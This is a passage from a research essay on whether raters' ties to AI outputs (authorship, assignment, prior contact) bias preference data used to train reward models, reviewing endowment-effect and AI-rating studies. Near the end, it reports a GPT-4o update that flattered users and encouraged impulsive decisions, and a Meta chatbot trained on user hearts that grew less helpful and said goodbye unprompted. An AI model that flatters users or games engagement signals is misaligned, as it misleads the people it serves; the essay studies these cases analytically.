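Here $x$ is the distance from the reference point, $\eta$ is the weight a person gives to gains and losses, and $\lambda > 1$ multiplies that weight for losses. With $\lambda = 2$, losing something hurts twice as much as gaining it pleases. Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that the reference point is what a person recently expected to have. On their view, owning a mug matters because owners expect to take it home.

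Heffetz and List (2011) tested the idea in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* by creating expectations without ownership. Each of 102 participants sat at a table with a mug and a pen and tossed a coin to assign them one of the two. In one group, participants had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned item and a 1% chance of being free to choose. In the other group, the chances were reversed. A quiz checked that everyone had understood. Participants then said which item they would take if they were free to choose.

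People were more likely to choose the item that a coin flip had assigned to them. But they were no more likely to choose it when they had a 99% chance of receiving it than when they had a 1% chance, so expectations could not explain the preference. In a second experiment with 434 people, the differences were small, often statistically insignificant and often in the opposite direction from what the expectations theory predicts. Heffetz and List conclude that expectations alone reproduce none of the endowment effect.

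The experiments also fairly test the weakest form of assignment, in which a coin toss links a person to an object they neither own nor hold. The first suggests that this link might sway choices a little, but the second, which was much larger, gives no reason to rely on that effect.

People can also read information into an assignment. Heffetz and List describe a study by Ericson and Fuster, who gave participants a mug and either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. When participants saw a coin decide their chance, 77% of those with the low chance wanted to keep the mug, compared with 44% of those with the high chance. When they couldn't see how it was decided, the pattern reversed, with 38% of the low-chance group and 71% of the high-chance group wanting to keep the mug. Some of them may have taken the restriction on swapping as a clue to the mug's value. An annotator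 who doesn't know why they were given a particular assistant could make the same kind of guess.

### Owning without selling

An owner might ask a high price for a mug because giving it up feels like a loss or because they have come to like it more, but only liking it more should raise a rating.

Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, cites evidence that the endowment effect and loss aversion are separate. Chapman and colleagues (2024) found in large representative samples that people with a stronger endowment effect were not more averse to losses when taking risks. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) took a more direct approach and asked owners to buy. They reported that people who already had a mug valued a second, identical one as highly as sellers valued theirs, even though these owners, like any other buyer, had only money to lose by the purchase.

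Lisa Shu used this design in *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* and also asked people how much they liked the mug, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to ratings. (She is not Suzanne Shu, who worked with Joann Peck on touch.) Ninety students took part in one of four conditions. All chose repeatedly between mugs and sums of money, and one of these choices would later count. They then answered seven questions about the mug, including how much they liked it and how stylish it was, with nothing at stake.

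| | Average value per mug | Average liking (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No mug, offered one | $2.47 | 4.06 |
| No mug, offered two | $2.22 | 4.35 |
| Has a mug, may sell it | $4.26 | 4.72 |
| Has a mug, offered a second | $4.52 | 4.74 |

Owners valued a second mug as highly as sellers valued their only one. Results from students who were offered two mugs rule out the explanation that a pair is worth more than twice as much as a single mug. Liking followed the same pattern as price, but the difference between people with and without a mug was smaller for liking (about two-thirds of a standard deviation) than for value (between 0.9 and 1). The difference in liking was close to the average of 0.57 in Białek and colleagues' meta-analysis.

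In this experiment, the ownership effect was at least as large with money at stake as without it. If owners had only been careless or polite on the rating scales, the effect should have shrunk when they had to choose between the mug and cash. But each group had only 22 or 23 people. The students also stated their prices first, and someone who has just turned down $4 for a mug may feel obliged to say they like it.

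Shu's second experiment is closer to paid annotation. The 78 participants received a flat $5, and half also received a mug. All then decided, for a series of cash amounts, whether a future participant should get a mug or the money, so they had nothing to gain from the result. On average, people with a mug treated a mug as worth $4.61 to the future participant, and people without one treated it as worth $3.56. It made no difference whether the future participant would gain a mug or give one up, which again counts against loss aversion.

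But when the same participants rated how much the stranger would like the mug, owners and non-owners gave almost identical answers. With about 39 people in each group, a difference of perhaps 0.4 standard deviations could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as the meta-analysis found. Shu doesn't explain the discrepancy. Asking about someone else's taste may have made people think about mugs in general, much as the owners in Achtypi and colleagues' research kept their judgments of quality separate from their own attachment.

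Annotators' work resembles both tasks. They choose between alternatives, as in the task where Shu found a bias, but their instructions often ask them to judge what a user would find helpful, as in the task where she didn't. We can't tell from this one small experiment which resemblance matters more. It does show that owners can still be biased when they are paid a flat fee and have no personal interest in the outcome.

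Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd point out that possession could also explain these results. They cite a 1995 study by Loewenstein and Adler, which showed that people have trouble anticipating the effect. Participants imagined owning a mug and predicted the price at which they would sell it. Once they had the mug, they wanted substantially more. Asking annotators whether a connection to an output affects their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

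### When ownership lowers a valuation

Owners do not always favour what they own. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas reported in 2021 that owners of a good became more optimistic about its quality than non-owners after the same good news, and more pessimistic after the same bad news.

Suppose that people with no tie to an assistant raise their rating by 0.5 points after a good answer and lower it by 0.5 after a bad one, while people who think of the assistant as theirs raise and lower it by 0.8. If good and bad answers were equally common, the two groups' average ratings would be the same, and a researcher who compared only the averages would find no effect of ownership.

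Unpleasant objects give a similar result. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd describe a 2011 study in which Suzanne Shu and Peck made a pen unpleasant to hold by coating its grip with adhesive and fine black sand. Touching the pen made owners feel more strongly that it was theirs, but it lowered the value that both owners and non-owners placed on it, and the gap between their valuations disappeared. Owners also showed more distaste for the pen than non-owners did. Evidently, feeling that something is "mine" does not guarantee liking it.

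This agrees with Ye's results for objects given at random and counts against the dissonance account. It suggests that a rater's tie to an AI output might exaggerate differences in quality as well as add a fixed bonus to its rating. An annotator could be more forgiving of "their" assistant's dull answers and harsher about its invented facts.

### Could an incentivised valuation replace a rating?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with an AI tool. They showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five contained errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three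 and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

These bids moved in the right direction, but not very far. If the tool had kept succeeding as often as it did in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, though, so they may have had good reason to expect a different success rate. The procedure gives people a reason to bid what they believe the tool is worth to them, but it does not make that belief accurate, so a sense of ownership could still inflate a truthful bid.

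There is also a more basic obstacle to using it for preference data. The diagrams had a correct answer, which the experimenters could reward. An annotator usually has no use for either answer, so their true valuation of both is close to zero, however much better one of them may be. Payment schemes for annotators have to reward something other than the annotator's own valuation. The three kinds of judgment therefore differ in what people report as well as in how much they stand to lose:

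| | Unpaid rating | Flat-fee annotation | Incentivised valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person reports** | How much they like something, or how good they think it is | Which answer they prefer, or which they think a user would prefer | What the good is worth to them, in money or in another good |
| **What misreporting costs** | Nothing | Usually nothing on a single item, though repeated disagreement with checkers may cost them work | Money or a worse outcome, but only pennies if the error is small |
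| **Which errors remain** | Carelessness, politeness, guesses about what the researcher wants, and any real change in liking | The same, with carelessness and idiosyncrasy reduced by checks, but not biases that the checkers share | Misunderstanding of the procedure, mistaken beliefs about quality, and any real change in what the good is worth to its owner |

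## When does a rater have a tie to a model's output?

Whether a rater's attachment to "their" answer can change which answer they prefer depends largely on how the data are collected, such as who writes the prompt, or whether the next answer comes from the model the rater picked last time. None of the procedures below gives raters a model and tells them it is theirs. Assignment, the tie with the most controlled evidence, therefore seems rare in practice, while authorship and prior contact are common.

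### Comparing two fresh answers

In the simplest procedure, annotators compare two new responses that they had no part in producing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes one of the largest recent open datasets of this kind, from NVIDIA. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. For each pair, three to five people independently rated which response was better, and by how much, on a six-step scale. If the prompt was a longer conversation, they judged only the last answer. At most one of the annotators could have written any given prompt, and none had chosen the earlier answers.

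Annotators here have no tie that favours one response over the other, unless they use one of the 17 models at work and recognise its style. NVIDIA's filtering limits the effect of this by keeping the three annotations that agree best and dropping the pair if even these are more than two steps apart. The other annotators would usually outvote one person's preference for a familiar model, but a preference that most annotators share would remain in the data.

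Shared familiarity has probably become more common. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 people who had rated AI models for an earlier study in late 2023. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Raters with no prior contact with language models are getting hard to find, although people who sign up for two AI studies aren't typical.

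### Conversations that follow the rater's choice

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data through conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message asking for help with any task that could be done in text, saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that response, and the worker wrote the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in total.

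These workers had written the prompts, which is a form of authorship. But both responses answer the same prompt, so pride in a good question should raise both ratings equally. The main exception is when only one response agrees with an opinion in the prompt.

From the second turn on, the rater also has a tie to the answer they selected. Both new responses follow that answer, but one may be more consistent with it. Suppose a worker picks an answer that recommends descaling a kettle with bleach. On the next turn, one response gives the quantities and the other warns that the earlier advice was dangerous. Choosing the warning means accepting that the first choice was bad, which some people are reluctant to do. If they choose the quantities instead, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score responses that continue earlier bad advice above responses that correct it.

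A worker's tie to an answer could also extend to the model that wrote it. The two responses sometimes came from different models. If a worker preferred one model's answer on the first turn, that model's next answer will resemble it, even with the models' names hidden.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted workers' choices slightly better on the first turn than on later ones, and that accuracy hardly changed after the first turn. This is weak evidence against workers being loyal to their earlier choices, because a reward model takes the whole conversation as input and could learn to predict that loyalty too.

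The workers had a lot of prior contact with the models. At one stage, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic kept a selected group on throughout the project. In the final phase, it updated the models about once a week. These workers must have come to know the models' habits well, but both responses in a comparison came from Anthropic's own models, so the effect of familiarity would mostly cancel out.

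In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two. A worker who is proud of having tricked the model into explaining a bank robbery has a strong reason to choose that answer. The chosen answer counts as the worse one in this task, so the worker's favouritism would lower the reward model's score for it rather than raise it.

### Conversations that stay with the chosen model

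*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) makes the tie to a model explicit. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-scoring model then supplied all the later answers. On each further turn, participants rated two responses from that model, which differed only because of randomness in how it generated text.

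In later turns, both responses come from the model the participant chose, so attachment to that model can't favour either one. It can, however, distort comparisons of scores across turns. The dataset's totals imply that about 38,000 of its 68,000 ratings are for a model the participant had already chosen. Averaging all of a model's ratings would mix scores from people who had just encountered it with scores from people who had chosen it over other models.

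Comparing ratings from before and after a participant picks a model is an unreliable way to detect an ownership effect. The winner of the first turn probably won partly by luck, so its next answers should score somewhat lower on average, and this drop could hide a real increase in liking. The topic also changes as the conversation goes on, and participants no longer have three weaker answers to compare with.

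After each conversation, participants rated how well the chosen model had performed and their reasons for choosing it. These ratings bunched closer to the top of the scale than the same people's earlier ratings of how important each quality was to them. Participants may have been defending their choice, or they may have picked a good model.

*PRISM-X* avoids the lock-in. Participants wrote one prompt, saw answers from four anonymous models and picked a favourite, then kept talking to all four side by side for at least two minutes before ranking them. Researchers therefore have one judgment from before the conversations diverged and one from after. Participants could still have more contact with some models than others, since they decided which to talk to first and how long to spend on each.

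The models' order of popularity was the same after one answer as after the conversation, although the two leading models' advantage over the standard one grew slightly. The most popular model's odds of being someone's first choice rose from 1.46 times the standard model's to about 1.7 times. This could be because raters stayed loyal to an early choice, or because the conversation gave them more evidence that the model was better.

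### When the rater edits the answer

When raters edit a response, their own work is compared with the model's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators held conversations averaging 3.8 turns and compared answers from two models on each turn. Meta then encouraged them to improve the response they had chosen, by rewriting it or telling the model what to change. When they did, Meta ranked the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last, and trained its reward model on that ranking.

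A ranking of the edited response and the two originals contains three pairs, but the annotator compared only the originals. Meta inferred that the edited version wins the other two pairs, regardless of how much the editor likes it.

Any favouritism has to enter before the ranking, when the editor decides what to change and when to stop. Someone who overrates their own sentences will keep a change that a stranger would have undone. How much people overrate AI text they helped to write has to be measured in experiments, but the ranking doesn't correct for it if they do. Annotators also rated the strength of their preference only for the pair they had compared, so a change of two words might count as a full win.

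Ranking the edited response above the original may still be right most of the time. The annotator was trying to improve the original and could have left it alone if they saw no way to do so. Edits can also correct errors that both responses in a comparison share. If both give the wrong date for a battle, choosing between them gives the reward model no information about the right one, but an edit can supply it. If nine in ten edits were improvements, nine in ten of these labels would be correct, which would be respectable for preference data, given that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

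Clinicians have a real stake in getting their notes right, but their edits can cause a training problem that has little to do with vanity. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 AI-drafted medical notes that clinicians had revised. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add a recent blood result that was not in those inputs. This improves the note, but a model that learns to write such notes from the same inputs may learn to invent blood results.

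Real edited notes are confidential, so the team tested this with simulated edits. Three small open models summarised 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 then revised the drafts to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' on several measures but also increased unsupported content. When the team removed unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed within the evidence.

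These effects may be larger or smaller with real edits. The team also trained its models directly on the edited text, without a reward model. But a reward model trained to always prefer the edited version would learn to favour the same unsupported additions.

The personal edits are closest to an ownership effect. Clinicians differ over abbreviations and over whether to use bullet points or full sentences. Such an edit improves the note mainly by making it more like the editor's own. A developer could treat these changes as errors in a general model but as useful information in one that adapts to each user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) begins to analyse theoretically how different algorithms learn from edits, but the theory cannot determine whose taste a model should follow.

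### Feedback from people who chose the product

Many apps let users mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike paid annotators, these users have generally chosen the product and may have used it for months. Their attachment to it can affect which responses they mark, but it can't make them favour one response over another shown beside it, because they usually see only one.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether people would give a heart to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, but the team used a million training examples of which 100,000 had hearts. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that satisfied people who never use hearts.

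Suppose people who are fond of the assistant give hearts five times as often as everyone else. They probably also have different conversations with it. The reward model would then learn to score highly the kind of answer that fond users tend to receive, though nobody had judged it better than another answer. The hearts did cluster in certain areas, including personal writing and what Meta calls "AI bonding", and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

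Some answers attract more feedback for reasons other than attachment. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of chatbot users, who often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. A developer who treated copying as a sign of quality would undervalue good conversation.

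Meta also used its reward model to train new versions of the chatbot, then assigned users to the versions at random. The version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone was noticeably more cheerful, but it scored worse on helpfulness, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye when the user had shown no wish to leave.

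The best-documented case of user feedback affecting a major product is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

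This shows that ratings from a product's own users can enter training and probably help change a model's behaviour. It isn't evidence that ownership was responsible. OpenAI's explanation is that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, which they might do even with an assistant they had no attachment to. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

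OpenAI's tests before the release suggest that it is risky to rely on users to catch such a problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Checking a model with the same kind of feedback that helped train it is unlikely to reveal flaws in that feedback.

Some products also show users two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that these choices may train future models or only help to evaluate them, depending on the application. When both answers come from versions of the same product, loyalty to the product gives users no reason to prefer either, but familiarity might still lead them to favour the version whose style they know.

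### Do people like what they use, or use what they like?

An assistant's regular users could rate it highly because using it made them like it, or because the people it suited stayed while the others left. A survey of users would look the same either way.

Han and colleagues' data contain signs of self-selection. They compared new users' first-day feedback with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14. Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, while a thumbs-down rate ten points higher went with 7% lower odds. Because the feedback came on the first day, long use of the chatbot can't have caused it. The correlations are modest, and people who give hearts freely may differ in other ways, but they suggest that ratings collected in the second week will include fewer from people who disliked the product at the start.

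Meta randomly assigned versions to users, which solves only part of this problem. Random assignment prevents people who prefer the cheerful version from all ending up with it, so the 28% increase comes from a fair comparison between versions. But every participant was already using Meta's chatbot, and people who had given up on it or never tried it might have reacted differently.

An assistant may also suit its users because it has adapted to them. *PRISM-X* offers some evidence on this from people who didn't know which model they were talking to. One of its four models had learned from each participant's own ratings two years earlier, and another had learned from everyone's ratings together. After the opening answers, participants picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.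 Personal fit seems to have added little. But the personalised model was small by current standards, and a product that remembers a user's job and family may fit much better.

The right correction depends on why users favour their own assistant. If using an assistant inflates people's ratings of it, the ratings overstate how good its answers are. If self-selection explains the ratings, each one may be accurate, but the reward model learns mostly from people who kept using the assistant. That might suit a developer improving a product for its current users, but it is a poor basis for a model meant for everybody, because the data lacks ratings from the people the product served worst.

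### What do developers disclose about current practice?

The most detailed descriptions above date from 2022 to 2024, and leading developers may have changed their procedures since. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies are becoming more secretive overall. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, several of which bear directly on rater ties, such as where a company gets the usage data it trains on and what instructions it gives to the people who produce data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the team also changed many of the indicators and companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Midjourney, which trains on users' choices between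 pictures, tied for last place with a score of 14.

A California law now requires developers to summarise their training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures name no specific datasets, only broad categories such as data from users or human evaluators. Such a category could cover anything from a blind comparison to an annotator's rewrite of the answer they preferred, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the data behind a current model involves a tie.

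### Which response does the tie favour?

The table shows only the likely direction of the distortion. Its size also depends on how often each situation arises and how strongly raters react.

| Collection method | Tie | Does it favour one response over the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh responses to someone else's prompt (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | Usually none; prior contact if the rater recognises a model | No, unless the rater recognises one of them |
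| Two responses to the rater's own prompt (the first turn in Bai and colleagues' data) | Authorship of the prompt | Mostly no, but possibly the one that agrees with an opinion in the prompt |
| Conversation continues from the chosen response (later turns in Bai and colleagues' data) | Authorship, by selecting the earlier answer | Possibly the one that fits the earlier answer better |
| Conversation stays with the chosen model (PRISM) | Selection of the model, then prior contact | Not within a later turn, but the chosen model may gain when researchers compare scores across turns |
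| Conversation continues with every model (*PRISM-X*) | An early choice and uneven contact | Possibly the early favourite |
| Rater edits the chosen response (Llama 3) | Authorship | Yes, the edited version wins by construction |
| Hearts or thumbs on single responses (Meta's chatbot, ChatGPT) | Prior contact, mixed with self-selection | There is no second response, but the kinds of answer that attached users receive may gain |
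| Two versions side by side in a product (ChatGPT) | Prior contact, mixed with self-selection | Possibly the version with the familiar style |

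## Do people rate AI outputs higher when the outputs are theirs?

The most direct evidence comes from an art competition in which people made pictures with an AI image generator. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, found that people scored their own pictures almost two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than others scored the same pictures. But a cash prize depended on the scores, and annotators usually gain nothing by favouring an answer.

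### The AI art competition

The 432 participants were in three groups:

- 95 creators made an image with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and then judged it.
- 169 invested evaluators did the same, then judged images by four randomly selected creators.
- 168 uninvested evaluators judged images by four creators without using the generator themselves.

Everyone who made an image first took a short tutorial, then had to produce a portrait, a landscape or an abstract picture. They could generate as many versions as they liked and submit their favourite. This took about six minutes on average, and the median participant generated two images. Evaluators saw a creator's prompts and rejected versions as well as the final picture. All participants received $3.50, and the ten highest-scoring images each earned their maker another $25 and a place in an online gallery.

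The quality scores, which decided the prizes, ran from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good"). Participants also rated how far they agreed that the maker had used their creativity, on a seven-point scale that did not affect the prizes. The table shows the differences in points, with the same differences in standard deviations in brackets (one standard deviation was 2.40 points for quality and 1.73 for creativity).

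| Comparison | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Creators on their own images, compared with uninvested evaluators on the same images | +1.99 (0.83) | +0.90 (0.52) |
| Creators on their own images, compared with invested evaluators on the same images | +1.74 (0.73) | +0.43 (0.25), not significant |
| Invested evaluators on their own images, compared with the same people on other people's images | +1.57 (0.65) | +0.29 (0.17), not significant |
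| Invested evaluators on other people's images, compared with uninvested evaluators | +0.24 (0.10), not significant | +0.47 (0.27) |

The first three quality gaps are all larger than 0.57, the average mere ownership effect in Białek and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the makers had other reasons to give high scores.

### Prizes, choice and practice

Economists use incentive-compatible procedures that penalise misreporting. In this competition, creators could gain by inflating their own images' scores, without penalty. If a creator's own score counted equally with those of the 13 or so other people who judged the image, adding two points would have raised the image's average slightly, by about 0.14.

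Invested evaluators scored competing images slightly higher than uninvested evaluators did, though not significantly so. Lima and colleagues can't tell whether these participants were being fair or hadn't understood what they stood to gain, and suggest that people may find it more acceptable to inflate their own score than to sabotage someone else's. People who cared only about winning should have done both, so the lack of sabotage makes it a little less likely that the whole gap came from deliberate cheating.

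Creators also chose which image to submit, which could look like an ownership bias even if there were none. Suppose taste in images were entirely personal, and someone generated two and submitted the one they liked better. On average, they would like it 0.56 standard deviations more than a typical image, because the better of two random draws from a normal distribution lies that far above the mean. Other people would, on average, like it no more than a typical image.

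People's tastes overlap, which makes this effect smaller, and about a third of the 264 makers generated only one image. But 31 generated ten or more. Makers also wrote prompts for pictures they wanted to see, so even a first attempt may have suited its maker better than it suited a stranger.

The order of judging probably mattered less. Invested evaluators always rated their own image first, and scores fell by about 0.09 points with each additional image a participant judged. Since the other four images came second to fifth, this decline could account for about 0.24 of the 1.57 points. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for order.

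Finally, the creators' knowledge of how the generator worked can't easily explain the gap of 1.74 points, because the invested evaluators had used the generator too and also had an image in the competition. But creators knew their own picture better than anyone else did, so mere exposure to it could have raised the scores they gave it.

### Smaller gaps without a prize

Creators rated their own creativity 0.90 points higher than uninvested evaluators did, even though no money depended on these ratings. About half of that difference also appeared when invested evaluators rated strangers' creativity, which they scored 0.47 points higher than uninvested evaluators did. Having used the generator or entered the competition apparently made people more generous about anyone's creativity. For quality, creators rated their own work 1.99 points higher than uninvested evaluators did, while invested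 evaluators rated strangers' work only 0.24 points higher.

The remaining gaps in creativity, 0.43 and 0.29 points, are small. Each would have been statistically significant on its own, but neither was after the researchers corrected for testing several comparisons. I therefore lean towards a weak bias rather than none.

Makers also rated their own effort significantly higher than other people's, by 0.46 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. This may not be bias, since makers knew how hard they had tried, while evaluators had to guess from the prompts, the number of attempts and the time taken. Invested evaluators did not favour themselves on skill and, if anything, credited other people with slightly more.

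Lima and colleagues conclude that real rewards make people more self-serving. This is plausible, but the questions differed as well as the rewards. Someone can love a picture and readily admit that the software did most of the creative work. No group scored the quality of its images without a prize, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap in quality scores would be among unpaid raters.

The team proposes a useful extra condition in which some participants would enter the competition with an image the researchers had generated. These participants would want it to win as much as a creator would, but would not have written the prompt, chosen the picture or used the generator. If they still scored it well above other images, the prize or the assignment would be enough to create favouritism. If they didn't, creators' favouritism would probably depend on making or choosing the image.

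A second proposed group would make images without entering a competition, which would separate the effect of using the generator from the effect of competing. A version that combined both ideas, with an assigned image and no competition, would be very close to Beggan's original experiment, with a picture in place of the drink insulator.

### Painters, owners and buyers

An older experiment included a group much like the missing one, but with paintings by human artists. Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011), in *The Creativity Effect*, invited students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to enter one of their own paintings in one of two contests. Each contest had ten paintings and a $100 prize, to be awarded by an expert. The researchers also recruited law students and randomly made each one an owner or a buyer. They told each owner that one of the paintings was theirs and would earn them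 the $100 if it won. Painters and owners named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of the prize, and buyers named the most they would pay for a painting's chance. All three groups then rated the painting's quality, and nothing depended on their ratings.

| | Average price for the chance to win | Estimated chance of winning | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | about $75 | 53% | 8.35 |
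| Owners | about $41 | 42% | 5.56 |
| Buyers | about $18 | 32% | 5.18 |

With ten paintings competing for $100, the average chance was worth $10. Everyone was too optimistic, and the painters most of all.

For AI ratings, the most informative comparison is between owners and buyers. Owners asked for more than twice what buyers offered, yet they rated the paintings' quality only 0.38 points higher, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Owners had only been told that a painting was theirs, like an annotator who reads "your assistant". A possible $100 also depended on the painting, which should have strengthened any attachment. But with only about 20 people in each group, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the meta-analysis found.

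The rules may have exaggerated the difference between buyers' and sellers' prices. A successful buyer would pay the amount they had offered, so buyers had a reason to bid low. Sellers would receive the buyer's offer whatever minimum they had named, so they had no reason to ask for too much. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between painters and owners, or the quality ratings.

Painters rated quality about one and a half standard deviations higher than owners did. This is a large difference, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be painters. The art students had picked which painting to enter, had spent much longer with it and may see more in a painting than law students do. Among the painters, neither emotional attachment nor hours of work predicted their asking price. Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute the high prices mainly to overconfidence about winning.

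Their earlier experiment did use random assignment. Some participants wrote a haiku for a $50 contest, others (the owners) were given the chance of winning attached to someone else's haiku, and a third group bid for such a chance. Writers wanted an average of $20.05 for their chance and bidders offered $9.21. Writers' and owners' prices did not differ significantly, so writing the poem had no detectable effect on price beyond that of owning its chance to win.

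For the paintings, mere ownership raised prices far more than it raised judgments of quality, which suggests that prices are a poor guide to ratings. If they were a good guide, most of the favouritism in the AI art competition would have come from owning an entry, and little from making it, because prompting an image is much closer to writing a haiku than to painting a canvas. Prompting an image and writing a haiku each take five or ten minutes and are done at someone else's request.

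### How much ownership do people feel over AI text?

Studies of writing give a reason to expect less bias than in the art competition, because people often don't feel that AI-generated text is theirs. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to produce short stories of 150 to 200 words. Each person wrote one story alone and three by prompting GPT-3.5 with prompts of different lengths. They then answered questions about personal ownership, responsibility and connection to the story, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7:

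| How the participant produced the story | Felt ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A three-word prompt | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Writing it without AI | 6.29 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, so the finished stories resembled the prompts more closely. In a second experiment with 34 people, the increase in felt ownership from longer prompts levelled off. Ownership scores were about 4.6 whether the minimum prompt length was 150, 175 or 200 words, compared with 6.19 for stories written alone. Participants could therefore write a prompt longer than the story and still feel less ownership of it than of a story they wrote alone.

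These scores are low compared with those for people's own writing, but not compared with those in ownership experiments. A long prompt produced about as much felt ownership as having a chocolate bar on the desk did in Reb and Connolly's first experiment (4.34 out of 7), which was enough to make people value the chocolate more. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed. It also doesn't apply to very short prompts, and people tend to write short ones. Prompts averaged 35 words in Joshi and Vogel's third experiment, which set no minimum length.

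Their follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), made participants hold down the send button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down repeatedly, unless they wrote a longer prompt. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button to 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. All 29 participants used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain some of the rise. A second group, who also received AI suggestions for expanding their prompts, wrote much longer prompts with the delay and the slider but felt no more ownership than the first group. Mental demand predicted ownership better than prompt length did. One participant felt slightly more connected to the story after using the slider because "I sort of had to work for it".

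People may also publicly claim text that they don't feel is theirs. In two studies with 30 and 96 participants, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that users did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but also did not declare the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. The overall pattern was the same whether or not the text was personalised.

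Personalisation did seem to increase felt ownership of software. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had an AI model build small apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones. Felt ownership averaged 3.49 out of 5 when the model was given information about the user's interests, compared with 2.88 when it wasn't. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. Control is supposed to be one of the main sources of ownership, but allowing people up to three revisions had no detectable effect. However, each revision rebuilt the whole app and could discard parts the user liked.

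Among people who could revise, those who asked for one change rated their ownership at 3.49 out of 7 and their satisfaction at 5.00, while those who asked for three changes gave ratings of 2.57 and 3.72. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that people revised most when the first version suited them badly. If so, disliking an output may also make people feel less ownership of it, and a correlation between ownership and high ratings wouldn't show that ownership had raised the ratings.

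In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like theirs and one that didn't. Respondents tended to feel that work was theirs when they had led, reworked or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Approving suggestions closely resembles choosing the better of two responses, which suggests that a single choice creates little ownership. The survey had 64 respondents, many of them heavy AI users from the researchers' own networks, so it is better at suggesting causes than at measuring them.

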